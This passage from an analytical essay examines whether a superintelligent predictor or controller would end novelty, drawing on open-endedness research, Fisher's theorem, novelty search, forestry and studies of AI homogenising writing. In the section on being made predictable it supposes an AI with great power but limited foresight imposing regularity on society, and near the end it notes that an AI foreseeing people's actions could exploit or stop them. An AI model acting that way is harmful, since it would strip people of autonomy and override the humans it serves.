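A perfect predictor's loss is always zero, so it never has the rise in loss that counts as novelty or the fall that counts as learning. By this definition, the second step of the argument is correct. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in AlphaZero's play.

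An observer can run out of novelty without being able to predict everything. If she knows that a quantum device gives heads and tails with equal probability, every result will still carry 1 bit of surprise, but the results never get harder to predict and she has nothing left to learn from them. Irreducible surprise therefore doesn't guarantee open-endedness, so the argument can't be answered just by pointing out that chaos and quantum noise would always surprise a superintelligence.

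Other researchers doubt the definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds that no rigorous definition exists and proposes one under which better performance must keep requiring new information at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) repeats the more basic objection that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure chosen in advance. Hughes and colleagues answer that once somebody fixes the observer, anyone can test whether a system is open-ended for that observer. Their definition is also stricter than ordinary usage. If each of a composer's pieces were exactly as surprising as the last, her work would fail the novelty condition, although most people would still call each piece new.

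### Who holds the seed

A *pseudo-random generator* is a program that turns a short number, called the seed, into a long series of digits that look random. One simple generator squares the seed, divides by 253 and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps with each new remainder. It prints 1 for each odd remainder and 0 for each even one. From the seed 3, the remainders are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31 and 202, so the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

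An outsider could break this generator by trying every possible seed, so real ones use much larger numbers. If the outsider can't find the seed, each digit carries about 1 bit of surprise for him, like a coin toss, but none for whoever holds the seed, because she can calculate every digit in advance.

An outsider with unlimited computing power would fall in between. Suppose the seed has 128 binary digits. Each printed digit rules out about half the remaining seeds, so after roughly 128 digits she would usually know the seed and be able to predict the rest. An ordinary outsider has far too little computing power for that search. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that, to observers with limited computing time, a secure generator's output is almost as unpredictable as possible and contains almost no structure to learn. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, though much of modern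 cryptography assumes they do.

The digits never stop surprising the outsider, but they aren't open-ended for her, because they never get harder to predict and she doesn't learn to predict them any better. Surprise may be necessary for novelty as Hughes and colleagues define it, but it isn't sufficient.

The example also reveals the gap in the argument's third step. The seed holder's foresight doesn't reduce novelty for the outsider. Likewise, if a superintelligence could foresee the next century of mathematics and kept quiet, mathematicians would have as much to discover as before. It follows only that nothing would be new *to the predictor*. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) similarly treats emergence as relative, so whether a system's behaviour counts as emergent depends on the theory the observer already has.

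If the seed holder publishes the seed, the outsider's surprise disappears too. A superintelligence that answered every question could similarly leave human researchers little to discover for themselves, but its answers would be new to them. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, played winning moves that professionals would almost never have chosen, and people improved by studying its play. Hughes and colleagues even argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended for human observers.

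Hughes and colleagues add that a system stays open-ended for people only as long as they can learn from it. An average Go player, for example, can't work out how to improve by watching AlphaZero's strangest games. They also imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs both new and instructive, a far more knowledgeable alien may find nothing new in them, and a mouse can't understand them at all. People who lived with a superintelligence would be more likely to find its work incomprehensible than to find nothing new in it.

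### Expected but still new

The argument's first step, that a thing must surprise someone to be new, is also doubtful. In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle looked there from Berlin and found Neptune, which was still a major discovery even though it was expected. Similarly, even if someone had foreseen every detail of the first television set, it would still have been new, because no television had existed before it.

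*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of newness. *Variation* is a change that the existing model of a system allows for, *innovation* changes the model, and *transformation* changes the concepts used to build models. In a model of a country's transport, for example, a late train is variation, a new railway line is innovation, and the first aeroplane might be transformation. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation and transformation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly requires a strongly open-ended system to change the rules that determine which future states it can reach.

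A perfectly predicted system could meet these standards. If researchers run a deterministic simulation of evolution twice from the same starting state, the same innovations appear at the same moments in both runs. The researchers can predict everything in the second run, but it produces as many innovations as the first.

The scheme still depends partly on an observer, because somebody has to choose the model. In a model that tracked every atom, the first aeroplane would count as mere variation, since it would be just another arrangement of atoms. But the observer doesn't need to be ignorant of what will happen to choose a model.

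### Undecidability and growing complexity

Novelty may still conflict with predictability even if it can exist without a surprised observer. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) looks for such a conflict in systems that follow a fixed, computable rule from a known starting state.

Under the simplest definition given by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, a system shows open-ended evolution if, whatever its complexity now, it will be more complex at some later time. A program that counts upwards in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) is completely predictable, yet it meets this definition because it eventually prints every number, including very complicated ones. They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity must keep rising without falling back far.

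They use three measures of complexity that count random data as simple. The easiest to explain is *sophistication*. It splits the description of an object into a program that captures its structure and leftover data with no pattern, and counts only the length of the program. A record of a million coin tosses is long but has almost no sophistication. The other two measures are a variant of sophistication and the time it takes to compute an object from a nearly minimal description.

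Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call an organism *adapted* if a short program can work out the relevant facts about its environment, such as where the food is, from the organism's own state. Suppose a system becomes adapted again and again, at times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on. They prove that if its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no program can calculate δ*ᵢ* from *i*, or even list infinitely many of these times without mistakes.

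The proof relies on the idea that a timetable would give a short description of every state on it. If a program could calculate δ*ᵢ*, anyone could reconstruct the *i*th adapted state from the system's rule and starting state, the timetable program, and the number *i*. The rule, starting state and program never get longer. Most large numbers have no pattern, so *i* usually counts as leftover data and adds hardly any sophistication. The allowance for *i* grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is about 6 when *i* is a billion billion. The sophistication of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to a low level, and the evolution would not be strongly open-ended.

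This theorem is the closest anyone has come to proving that predictability limits novelty regardless of the observer. No program can predict the timetable, but anyone can still find the system's state at a given step by running it that far. The theorem therefore does not show that a system must stop evolving if a predictor can foresee each of its states.

The argument also depends heavily on its definitions. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that an algorithm devised by Charles Bennett may be a counterexample. Their only example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a mathematical model by Gregory Chaitin. No computer could carry out that model's rule, so they have not given an example of a computable system with this property.

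The theorem may not apply to the real world, because it assumes infinitely many possible states. In a finite world, complexity can't grow forever, and a long enough table could list everything that ever happens. Predicting just the next thousand years also requires only finitely many adaptation times. Some program can print that list, though possibly nobody knows which one.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) concludes that no single physical system can be an unlimited source of novelty, so any unlimited supply would have to come from outside it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), however, reports that systems with limited resources can achieve open-ended evolution if their rules depend on their own state.

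A finite supply can also be enormous. A protein 200 amino acids long can take about 10²⁶⁰ forms, since each position can hold any of 20 kinds of amino acid. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, calculate that the universe could not produce them all in 10³⁹ times its present age, even if every particle in it did nothing else. Interesting things could therefore run out long before possible ones do. AdA, an AI agent that learns tasks in a simulated world, had 25 billion task variants to practise on, yet its behaviour began to show less novelty after about a month of training.

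### Kauffman's unlistable possibilities

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman rejects the argument's premise that someone could predict everything. He and his co-authors start from a system's *phase space*, the set of all states it could be in. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) uses the example of seven billiard balls. A physicist can specify every possible combination of their positions and speeds before the first shot. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for evolution, because evolution keeps creating new kinds of possibility.

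Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly. Once some animals could fly, natural selection began to act on properties of feathers that had not mattered before. If biologists can't name the relevant variables in advance, they can't write equations for how those variables will change. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law determines the course of evolution. They prefer to say that each new species *enables* others, by creating niches they might fill, rather than causes them.

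They argue that nobody can name the variables because parts have no definite list of uses. Someone can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a tin of paint or stab an attacker, and the uses have no natural order or end. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) adds that nobody can deduce from an engine block's use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) extends the claim to culture and the economy. If this is right, a superintelligence could not list the inventions of the next century or the species of the next million years.

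However, the claim about lists is false if taken literally. A simple program can print every string of 100 letters and spaces. Its roughly 10¹⁴³ lines would include every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in 100 characters, even uses nobody has thought of. The list is useless because almost all of it is nonsense and people have no quick way to pick out the lines that work. A superintelligence might be much better at picking them out.

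*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) goes further and claims that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the future of evolution, because we can't prove that two unlistable sets of uses are the same. This does not follow, since mathematicians constantly work with sets that no one can list, such as the numbers between 0 and 1, which the physics of billiard balls depends on.

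A more serious objection is that a predictor could ignore uses. If it tracked every atom in a forest, it would foresee a certain animal leaving a branch and landing on another tree, even without a concept of flight. Longo and colleagues reply that some mutations are random quantum events, and that what exists depends on history because the universe will never try most possible molecules. They also argue that biology has to describe organisms at their own level, as Galileo described falling bodies without mentioning atoms.

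Kauffman is right about mutations, so even an ideal predictor could give only probabilities. The point about history does not strengthen his argument, because a simulation of the atoms would follow the history step by step. The comparison with Galileo shows that biologists need their own concepts, but it does not show that prediction without them must fail. Kauffman's argument is therefore good evidence that no one will find a short set of laws from which to deduce evolution, but weaker evidence against a predictor with vast data and computing power.

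Even evolution sometimes repeats itself. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates evolved very similar eyes independently. Someone who had seen only one of these eyes could reasonably have guessed that something like it would appear again.

### Popper, Bergson and knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper applied a similar idea to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that the future course of history is unpredictable because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. For example, if we could say today what physicists will discover in 2050, we would already have discovered it.

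Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition, because he uses "future knowledge" to mean knowledge that people will have later and don't have now. A professor could equally tell his students that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to. He would be right, but he would not have shown that the exam has any such questions. The article accepts that there will almost certainly be unforeseen discoveries, but says the evidence for this is past experience rather than logic. It adds that some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build it, so a forecaster may foresee the general idea of an invention without its details.

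Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that Popper did not regard the short version of his argument as a logical proof, but claimed to have a separate proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. This resembles the limits on self-prediction that Wolpert and others have proved, and it would apply to a superintelligence. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper's argument against some of its critics, but finds that it depends on a weak form of the historical prediction that Popper wanted to refute. For instance, Popper has to assume that knowledge will continue to shape history.

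The argument about self-prediction does not rule out an AI that predicts people's discoveries, since those are not its own results. But a complete prediction of a discovery contains the discovery. The French philosopher Henri Bergson, a predecessor of both Kauffman and Popper on this subject, believed that life and thought continually create things no one could have foreseen. He made the point about art when an interviewer asked him what the great play of the future would be like. He replied that if he knew, he would write it.

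Suppose a superintelligence predicts a chemist's next ten years by simulating her in detail. In the eighth simulated year, she invents a better battery. The AI did not know about the battery until that point in the simulation, so the invention is new to it. When the real chemist invents the battery years later, it is new to everyone except the AI. The prediction has moved the novelty earlier, into the simulation, without removing it.

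If invention is computationally irreducible, the AI has no faster method than this kind of simulation. If there is a shortcut, the AI can design the battery without simulating the chemist, which makes the AI the inventor. In both cases, something has to produce the new idea before anyone can predict it in full. Bergson's reply therefore weakens the claim that a predictor could end all novelty, but not the worry that people might no longer be the ones who produce it.

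Popper still thought people should try to improve society. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", a form of feedback control in which a government tackles one problem at a time, watches for unintended effects and corrects them.

### Being predicted and being made predictable

The claim that evolution, markets and science depend on novelty also needs more care, because they depend on different things. Evolution by natural selection needs organisms that differ from one another. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two kinds of bacteria, and each bacterium of one kind leaves two offspring while each of the other leaves four. The average is three. In the next generation, the second kind is twice as common as the first, and the average rises to (2 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.33. If offspring always resemble their parents, the general rule is

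increase in average offspring = variance in offspring ÷ average offspring

Here the variance is 1 and the average is 3, so the increase is one third. If the bacteria were identical and each left three offspring, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing. The formula has no term for whether somebody predicted the result, so an outsider's perfect foresight would not affect natural selection.

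Markets and science depend more on people's ignorance. Hayek pointed out that nobody would hold a race if the winner were already known, and the same applies to laboratories. Chemists test ten drugs because they don't know which will work. If everyone had all the answers, the tests would stop, but only because they would be unnecessary. The chemists would still need them if only the predictor had the answers.

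Being predicted is very different from being made predictable. Suppose a pianist ends each concert with one of eight pieces, and her audience thinks all eight equally likely. A perfect predictor knows which she will choose. It can keep quiet or announce her choice beforehand, and we assume an announcement doesn't change her mind. Alternatively, the owner of the hall can order her to play the same piece every night.

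| Situation | Predictor's surprise per night | Audience's surprise per night | Different pieces in a long season |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses and the predictor keeps quiet | 0 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| She chooses and the predictor announces it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 8 |
| The owner imposes one piece | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

The predictor's surprise is zero in every row, so we can't use it to tell whether anything has been lost. An announcement spoils the audience's surprise but leaves all eight pieces in the programme. The owner's order removes seven of them, so neither the pianist nor the audience can learn anything by comparing the pieces. Hughes and colleagues' definition can't capture this difference because it covers only observers who don't intervene in the system they watch.

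Popper's account of long-range forecasts suggests how someone could enforce regularity on a whole society. He argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Modern society has none of these properties, but a ruler could try to impose all three by closing the borders, freezing institutions and making people follow fixed routines. A perfect predictor would not need to do this to make its forecasts, so an AI with a lot of power but limited foresight would have the most reason to try it.

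A controller could also plan for variety, for example by ordering the pianist to play all eight pieces in rotation. But the programme would contain only pieces the controller had thought of. If it wanted her to find a ninth piece that it didn't know, it would have to let her choose, which total control rules out. Outcome control doesn't have to rule it out, because an owner who insists only that the concert ends by ten o'clock can let her choose the last piece.

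## What complex systems lose when variation is suppressed

Natural selection would continue even if it could be forecast perfectly, but it would stop if organisms no longer differed from one another. Forests, research and writing may also depend on variation. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the evidence on whether the variation has to be unplanned is much weaker.

### Fisher's theorem

The rule linking a rise in average offspring to variance is a simple form of the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If we divide each organism's number of offspring by the average, so that average fitness starts at 1, the rule becomes

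increase in average fitness = heritable variance in fitness

In the earlier bacteria example, half the bacteria start out leaving two offspring each and half leave four. The variance is 1/9, so the average number of offspring rises by a ninth in the first generation, from 3 to 3.33. Over the next three generations the gains shrink to 0.27, 0.18 and 0.10, because the faster kind takes over and the variance falls. By the tenth generation only one bacterium in 1,025 is of the slower kind, and adaptation has almost stopped.

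Suppose an antibiotic kills every bacterium of the faster kind and spares the slower. In a population of a million, just under a thousand survive. With two offspring each, they restore the population to about a million in ten generations. If someone had removed the slow bacteria to improve the average, none would have survived.

The theorem has limits. It counts only differences that offspring inherit, so selection gains nothing if some bacteria multiply faster merely because they landed near food. It also covers only part of the change in fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, a mathematical paper, splits the total into two sums over all the types in a population:

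change in average fitness = Σ (change in a type's share × its fitness) + Σ (a type's share × change in its fitness)

Only the first sum equals the variance. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* points out that a variance can't be negative, so selection by itself can only raise fitness. But the second sum can cancel the gain. Once the bacteria fill their dish and food runs short, each leaves one surviving offspring on average, however strongly selection favours one kind. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) extends Fisher's own model of these other influences and adds a term for the new variance from mutation.

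The theorem applies whatever the source of the variance. A plant breeder who crosses chosen varieties on a schedule supplies variance just as random mutation does. The theorem gives only the speed of adaptation at one moment, so it doesn't rule out a population adapting quickly into a dead end.

### Searching for novelty

Computer scientists call a problem *deceptive* if steady progress towards the goal leads to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using its distance from nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary program starts with simple networks, then repeatedly selects some and makes altered copies of them.

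In one version, the program selected networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. In another, it ignored the goal and selected robots that finished where few others had. It scored the novelty of a robot *x* as

ρ(*x*) = average distance from *x*'s final position to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots

The other robots included the current population and an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual when they first appeared. If a hundred robots have already got stuck in a dead end beside the goal, the next one to get stuck there scores almost nothing, but a robot that ends in an empty corner far from the goal scores well. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that selected networks at random.

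| What the program selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, against 56,000 for direct pursuit of the goal. The random version had plenty of variation but did no better than direct pursuit in the hard maze, so variation alone wasn't enough. Novelty search also kept unusual robots and built on them, including some that looked useless for reaching the goal.

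When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for direct pursuit of the goal, because robots could score well by wandering into empty space in ever new directions. Novelty search also depends on how the program measures difference. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the goal, it treated robots on opposite sides of the goal, but equally far from it, as the same, and it solved the ordinary hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that the measure should group together only candidates whose descendants have similar prospects. To choose such a measure, the designer must already know which features of behaviour matter, but not how they matter.

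Later experiments confirm that direct pursuit does badly in deceptive mazes, but novelty search has sometimes done worse than in earlier experiments. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), direct pursuit failed in all 50 runs on each of two harder mazes, and novelty search succeeded in only 14 of 50 runs on one of them. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), direct pursuit and random search both failed in all 100 runs.

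*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) reports a contrary result. One of its test problems is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A path that covers 63 squares has a nearly perfect score but may be nothing like a complete tour. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into regions and scored each separately. To choose a parent for the next generation, their program went through these scores in random order and kept only the best candidates on each. With 16 or 64 separate scores, it found longer tours than MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores the best solution of each kind. It also did better in a deceptive maze. MAP-Elites was generally better when the task was to reach as many different places as possible.

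A search can preserve variety without abandoning its goals. Under Boldi and colleagues' method, a path that covered one corner unusually well could survive despite a mediocre total score, which preserved variety as a side effect. The danger is in judging everything by one total score, and a controller could avoid that if it knew how to divide its goal into suitable parts.

### Forests, fires and brittle success

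German foresters in the nineteenth century judged forests largely by timber yield. They replaced old forests, about three quarters of them broadleaved, with rows of conifers, often only Norway spruce or Scots pine. They also cleared away underbrush and dead trees. The political scientist James Scott treats the result as a warning to planners of all kinds.

The first crop grew very well, and because spruce can take eighty years to mature, the success lasted a long time. The second crop did worse, and over two or three generations of pure spruce, production commonly fell by 20 to 30%. The first trees had drawn on soil that the old forest had built up, and the cleared forest floor no longer replaced it. Storms could also more easily flatten trees of one species and age all at once, and insects that specialised in spruce multiplied.

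Foresters used feedback from their forests throughout, but they measured only the timber, which looked excellent, and neglected the soil organisms on which later timber depended. The damage took about a century to become clear. A controller that corrects only the errors it can detect would have made the same mistake.

*Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) describes a general pattern in which managers succeed at first in holding one quantity steady, but the system loses natural variation and, with it, *resilience*. *Adaptive Management a Personal History* (Holling and Sundstrom, 2015) defines resilience as the ability to be changed by a disturbance, reorganise, and still work in basically the same way. Once the system has lost resilience, a shock it would previously have absorbed can do great damage. Holling and Meffe recommend that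 managers keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

Suppressing small forest fires can make later ones more destructive. In 1935, the US Forest Service set a goal of controlling every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was discovered. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent small fires had burned needles, brush and saplings while leaving large trees alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hectare gains a tonne of this fuel each year and its mature pines can survive a fire that burns up to 20 tonnes. A fire every ten years would burn at most 10 tonnes. After sixty years of suppression, 60 tonnes would have built up, and the next fire to escape control would kill the pines.

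Fire suppression is only one cause of severe fires. Hotter, drier weather also makes them worse, and some forests, such as Yellowstone's lodgepole pine forests, burned rarely but severely long before anyone fought fires there.

These cases are good evidence that suppressing variation can cause delayed harm, but they don't show how often it does, because writers on the subject picked cases that went wrong. People also suppress variation when they purify drinking water and standardise screw threads, and few regret the lost variety. Holling and Meffe's rule allows for this by applying only to "critical" variation, but the foresters' problem was that they didn't know which variation was critical.

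### Narrowing linked to AI

People can also become more alike without anyone ordering them to, if they all take suggestions from the same source. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. In another, Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

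In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested where in the process the narrowing happens. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors on set topics and explained them. Some worked without AI, some received both metaphors and explanations from an AI, and others invented their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanation. Dong and Yakura converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured its similarity to the average of the others on the same topic. A value of 1 would mean no variety.

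| How people used AI | Similarity, native speakers | Similarity, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| For ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| For explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

If diversity is defined as one minus similarity, AI ideas reduced it by about 6% among native speakers and 9% among non-native speakers. Using AI only for explanations had no statistically detectable effect on the variety of metaphors, but the explanations themselves became more alike.

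The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers one small creative task. It still gives a reason to think that narrowing depends on how people use AI. But individual writers may have an incentive to use it in the way that shrinks the group's range, because independent judges generally rated a writer's work as more creative when AI had supplied the idea.

A much larger study suggests a similar conflict in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* later accepted, compares research that uses AI with research that doesn't across the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI had more influence and advanced faster in their careers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a three- to fivefold gain in output and citations. But in every field, research using AI covered a narrower range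 of topics, drew less engagement from later researchers, and produced more overlapping work.

However, an individual AI paper, together with the papers that cited it, covered a broader area than a comparable paper without AI. The study also can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, because topics with abundant data, for instance, might attract both AI and many researchers.

AI may narrow which scientific ideas are accepted, as well as which are produced. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that peer reviews written by language models are already affecting the criteria that reviewers apply to all scientific papers, including those written without AI.

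This narrowing came from many people relying on similar tools, not from anyone's ability to predict people. The design of those tools can change the outcome. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers and an AI repeatedly influence one another. Depending on how the AI works, the writers either converge on one norm or each settle into a style of their own.

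### Variety under management

A capable controller could take all this into account. It would not plant a continent with spruce or give every scientist the same assistant. It could store seeds, pay for unfashionable research, and let small fires burn. It could use a quantum device to make random choices, or test millions of alternatives in simulation before changing anything in the real world.

Novelty search itself supports this reply, because the program controls the variety it produces. It determines what counts as different, keeps an archive, and selects which robots reproduce. Its random changes normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so anyone with the seed could predict a whole run. The search would still work just as well, because it depends on the robots being different, whether or not they surprise anyone.

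Planned variety can even protect against events that no one can forecast. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry, in random order. One crop multiplies its seed fourfold in a wet year and dies in a dry one, while another does the opposite. A farmer who sows only one crop loses everything in the first bad year. If she sows equal amounts of both each year, she doubles her total every year, and she needs to know only that both kinds of year occur.

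She chose her two crop varieties for their response to rain and did not consider frost, so her plan fails if a hard frost kills both. A weed at the edge of the field might survive the frost, but she had no reason to keep it. Similarly, there was no reason to keep the slow bacteria before the antibiotic arrived.

German foresters tried to repair their forests by putting up nesting boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees and by reintroducing spiders and ant colonies. Schoolchildren looked after the ants. The results were mixed. The foresters had replaced some of the creatures they knew were missing, but the forests still consisted of a single kind of tree.

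Simulation has a related weakness. A nineteenth-century forester's simulation would have left out much of the life in the soil, and running it a thousand times would not have revealed the omission. A superintelligence would know far more about soil and make fewer such mistakes. But where its own knowledge ran out, it too would have to test its simulations against real forests, and some of those tests would take as long as trees take to grow.

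Adding randomness helps only with the features the controller allows to vary. Dong and Yakura tried to replace their human writers with simulated ones. They gave three language models the participants' ages, education, first languages and other details, and asked for the same metaphors. The best model's pool was 75.3% as diverse as that of the people who worked without AI, and every simulated pool was less varied than every human one. When they made the models' word choices more random, diversity rose but levelled off below the human range. One model went beyond that level, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

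Using several models may not solve the problem. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of ways to make models more creative, found that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models still had a lot in common. These results are for today's models, and Dong and Yakura described each person with only a few background facts. A superintelligence could probably imitate human variety much better, but the results still show that apparently different sources can share the same gaps.

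A controller can also reduce existing variety through its own judgement. If every seed, theory or business has to pass one controller's test to continue, the survivors will share any weaknesses the test misses. The controller could correct for this by leaving some forests, laboratories and communities alone, including ones that look wasteful. This would reduce output somewhat and rule out total control, but it is compatible with outcome control as long as nothing that happens in these places can threaten the chosen outcomes.

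A controller needs a reserve of unplanned variety to the extent that it can't predict what will arise and what it will need. If it knew which trees would grow in an unmanaged forest and which diseases were coming, it could keep the trees it was going to need and cut down the rest. An outsider's secret foresight would not make the reserve any less useful to the controller.

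## Whether surprise is worth keeping, for people and for an AI

A controller that can't foresee what it will need has a practical reason to leave some variety unplanned. People may want an open future because they would enjoy life less if everything were settled in advance. Some writers hope that a superintelligence would value surprise and keep humans alive because it couldn't fully predict them. The claim about people concerns what makes a life good, while the claim about AI is a forecast of how a machine would behave, so either could be true without the other.

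### Whether interesting things run out

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer lives as a computer program and can change what he enjoys. He has written more than 300 comic operas and proved new theorems in group theory. Now he carves table legs; he has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) calls the passage horrifying. The essay belongs to a series on what he calls Fun Theory, which asks "will we ever run out of fun" (LessWrong Wiki, *The Fun Theory Sequence*).

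Learning uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover a general idea, such as a series of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube teaches her much less. A smarter mind learns faster, so it seems it would run out of interesting things sooner, but Yudkowsky replies that intelligence also brings new problems within reach. A chimpanzee can't use up the fun of a Rubik's Cube because it can't understand one. Interesting problems are neither trivial nor impossible, and he expects the supply of them to grow much faster than anyone could explore it.

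He finds a hint of this in mathematics. Among simple computers (Turing machines) with *N* internal states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the longest run takes 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps for *N* = 1 to 5. No program can calculate this number for every *N*, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Each larger machine might therefore show some new kind of behaviour that no earlier insight explains. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive. One commenter can't see why solving another arbitrary mathematical problem is better than carving another table leg. The example doesn't resolve this objection, because there could be endless things to learn but only a limited number worth learning.

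Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, is less hopeful about the supply. He imagines a world where people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well, and human effort no longer has any practical use, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, adding "interestingness" to the universe is one of several sources of meaning he considers for this world, along with tradition and tasks that a friend sets for us personally. But he suspects that interestingness, judged objectively, will peak around the time superintelligence arrives. If others have already had all the important ideas, each extra year of a very long life may bring less that is interesting.

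Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, as it does for Peer, but it wouldn't make the table legs more interesting. Bostrom also suggests that people evolved to value novelty because ancestors who looked for new information gained useful knowledge. This origin doesn't make the value an illusion, since evolution probably also explains why people value friendship.

How soon interesting discoveries run out depends on whether they have to be new to the world or only to the person making them. A superintelligence could quickly use up most of the discoveries that would be new to the world, but a library already holds more than anyone could learn in an ordinary lifetime.

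### Not knowing and not being needed

Iain Banks's Culture novels describe a rich and peaceful society run by superintelligences called Minds. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that its people have no unpredictable future to be curious about. If they want something, a Mind gives it to them instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves. But his main complaint is that the Minds have become the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride".

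Yudkowsky asks whether people would still want Minds nearby if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. He would rather let humans gradually become more intelligent and decide for themselves what to create. If superintelligences and people live together, he thinks either the superintelligences should stay out of people's affairs or people should have different emotions. One commenter replies that the Culture needs its Minds for protection, because ambitious humans have repeatedly destroyed their own civilisations. If that is right, the protection may be worth what people lose by living with Minds.

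A thought experiment separates the value of surprise from the value of being needed. Suppose a biologist spends ten years finding out how a parasite survives in the blood, unaware that a superintelligence already has the answer in a sealed envelope. Her work is as absorbing, and the result as surprising to her, as if the envelope didn't exist. If she had known about the envelope and could have opened it at any time, she might well have felt that her ten years were pointless. The answer is equally predictable in both cases, so the difference comes from her knowing that her effort was unnecessary.

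Unpredictability has little value by itself. The order of a well-shuffled pack of cards carries about 226 bits of surprise, but hardly anyone wants to hear it. Baras and Na'aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that readers had no reason to expect its abstract to be exactly 190 words long, yet nobody finds that number surprising. Not knowing what will happen isn't always pleasant either. Yudkowsky recommends that people have good reason to expect pleasant surprises without knowing what they will be, but a commenter in a discussion of *Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises* objects that people seem to enjoy holidays more when they plan them in advance.

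People therefore have reason to want to not know everything about their own future and, more importantly, to have some influence over it. A superintelligence could allow both, even if it privately foresaw everything they would do. They have reason to want to be unpredictable to the AI mainly for self-defence, since an AI that foresees their actions can more easily exploit or stop them.

### When the surprise is a catastrophe

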